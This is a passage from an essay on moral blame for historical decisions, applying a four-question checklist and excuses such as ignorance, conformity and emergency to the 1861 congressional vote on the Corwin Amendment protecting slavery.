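The pressure to conform might be a separate partial excuse. In a 1960s experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students sitting alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it. The result shows how strongly people copy one another, but not how much that excuses them, because slaveholders, unlike the students, had something to gain by keeping quiet.

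### A checklist, applied to 1861

A reviewer can put four questions to the record before reaching any verdict. The table applies them to the vote on the Corwin Amendment.

| Question | What it helps to judge | The record in 1861 |
|---|---|---|
| Which objections had people already made? | Whether ignorance is an excuse | Trumbull and Wade objected in the Senate, and about a third of those voting in each chamber voted no |
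| Who had no voice? | Whether the act was wrong, and whether the deciders were well informed | Four million enslaved people had no vote, and Congress had no black members until 1870 |
| What did the deciders avoid learning or discussing? | Blame and character | From 1836 to 1844 the House set aside antislavery petitions without debate |
| How easily could later people reverse it? | How much care the decision required | Supporters wanted a guarantee that no later amendment could remove |

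The amendment's supporters didn't have the Sumerian lord's excuse. Eighteenth-century opponents of slavery had already argued from natural law, Christian theology, economics and common sense, as Jorati (2025) describes in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*. By 1861 members of Congress could hear the case from colleagues in the opposing party. This dissent shows that the amendment's supporters had a chance to consider the objection, though it doesn't prove that the amendment was wrong, since nearly every law has opponents. They could also have learned what slavery was like from people who had escaped it, such as Frederick Douglass, who published an account of his life as a slave in 1845.

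The amendment would have closed the legal route by which the country abolished slavery four years later, and the enslaved people who would have suffered for the peace had no part in the bargain. That is a strong case for calling the vote wrong. Supporters could say that the amendment changed little in law and might prevent a war, and someone who was sure that it would prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths might hesitate to condemn the vote. Rhode Island's legislators could cite these objections to withdraw their state's approval in 2026 without blaming anyone who had given it.

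Some members are more to blame than others. Those who thought slavery was right could plead moral ignorance, but Rosen's contrast with Jefferson suggests that even Rosen would reject the plea. Baker hoped for emancipation, so he couldn't plead ignorance. His excuse would have to be the emergency, since seven states had already declared that they were leaving the Union. Stanton is harder to excuse, because he wanted to protect slavery from the change of opinion he foresaw.

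We can learn less about character from the episode. Lincoln, who had no vote in Congress, accepted the amendment, but less than two years later he issued the Emancipation Proclamation.

Given what members knew in February 1861, the decision looks better than its failure suggests. Mason had told the Senate that Virginia would not move, but in early April Virginia's convention rejected secession by about two to one, so the hope of keeping the upper South was not foolish. Offering a permanent rule to meet an emergency of a few months is harder to defend. The framers of 1787 had at least set an end date for their protection of the slave trade. Supporters might answer that the South wanted permanence and would have given nothing for a temporary promise. In that case, supporters knew they were offering the freedom of people not yet born in exchange for peace, and a reviewer can condemn that offer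 without faulting their forecast.
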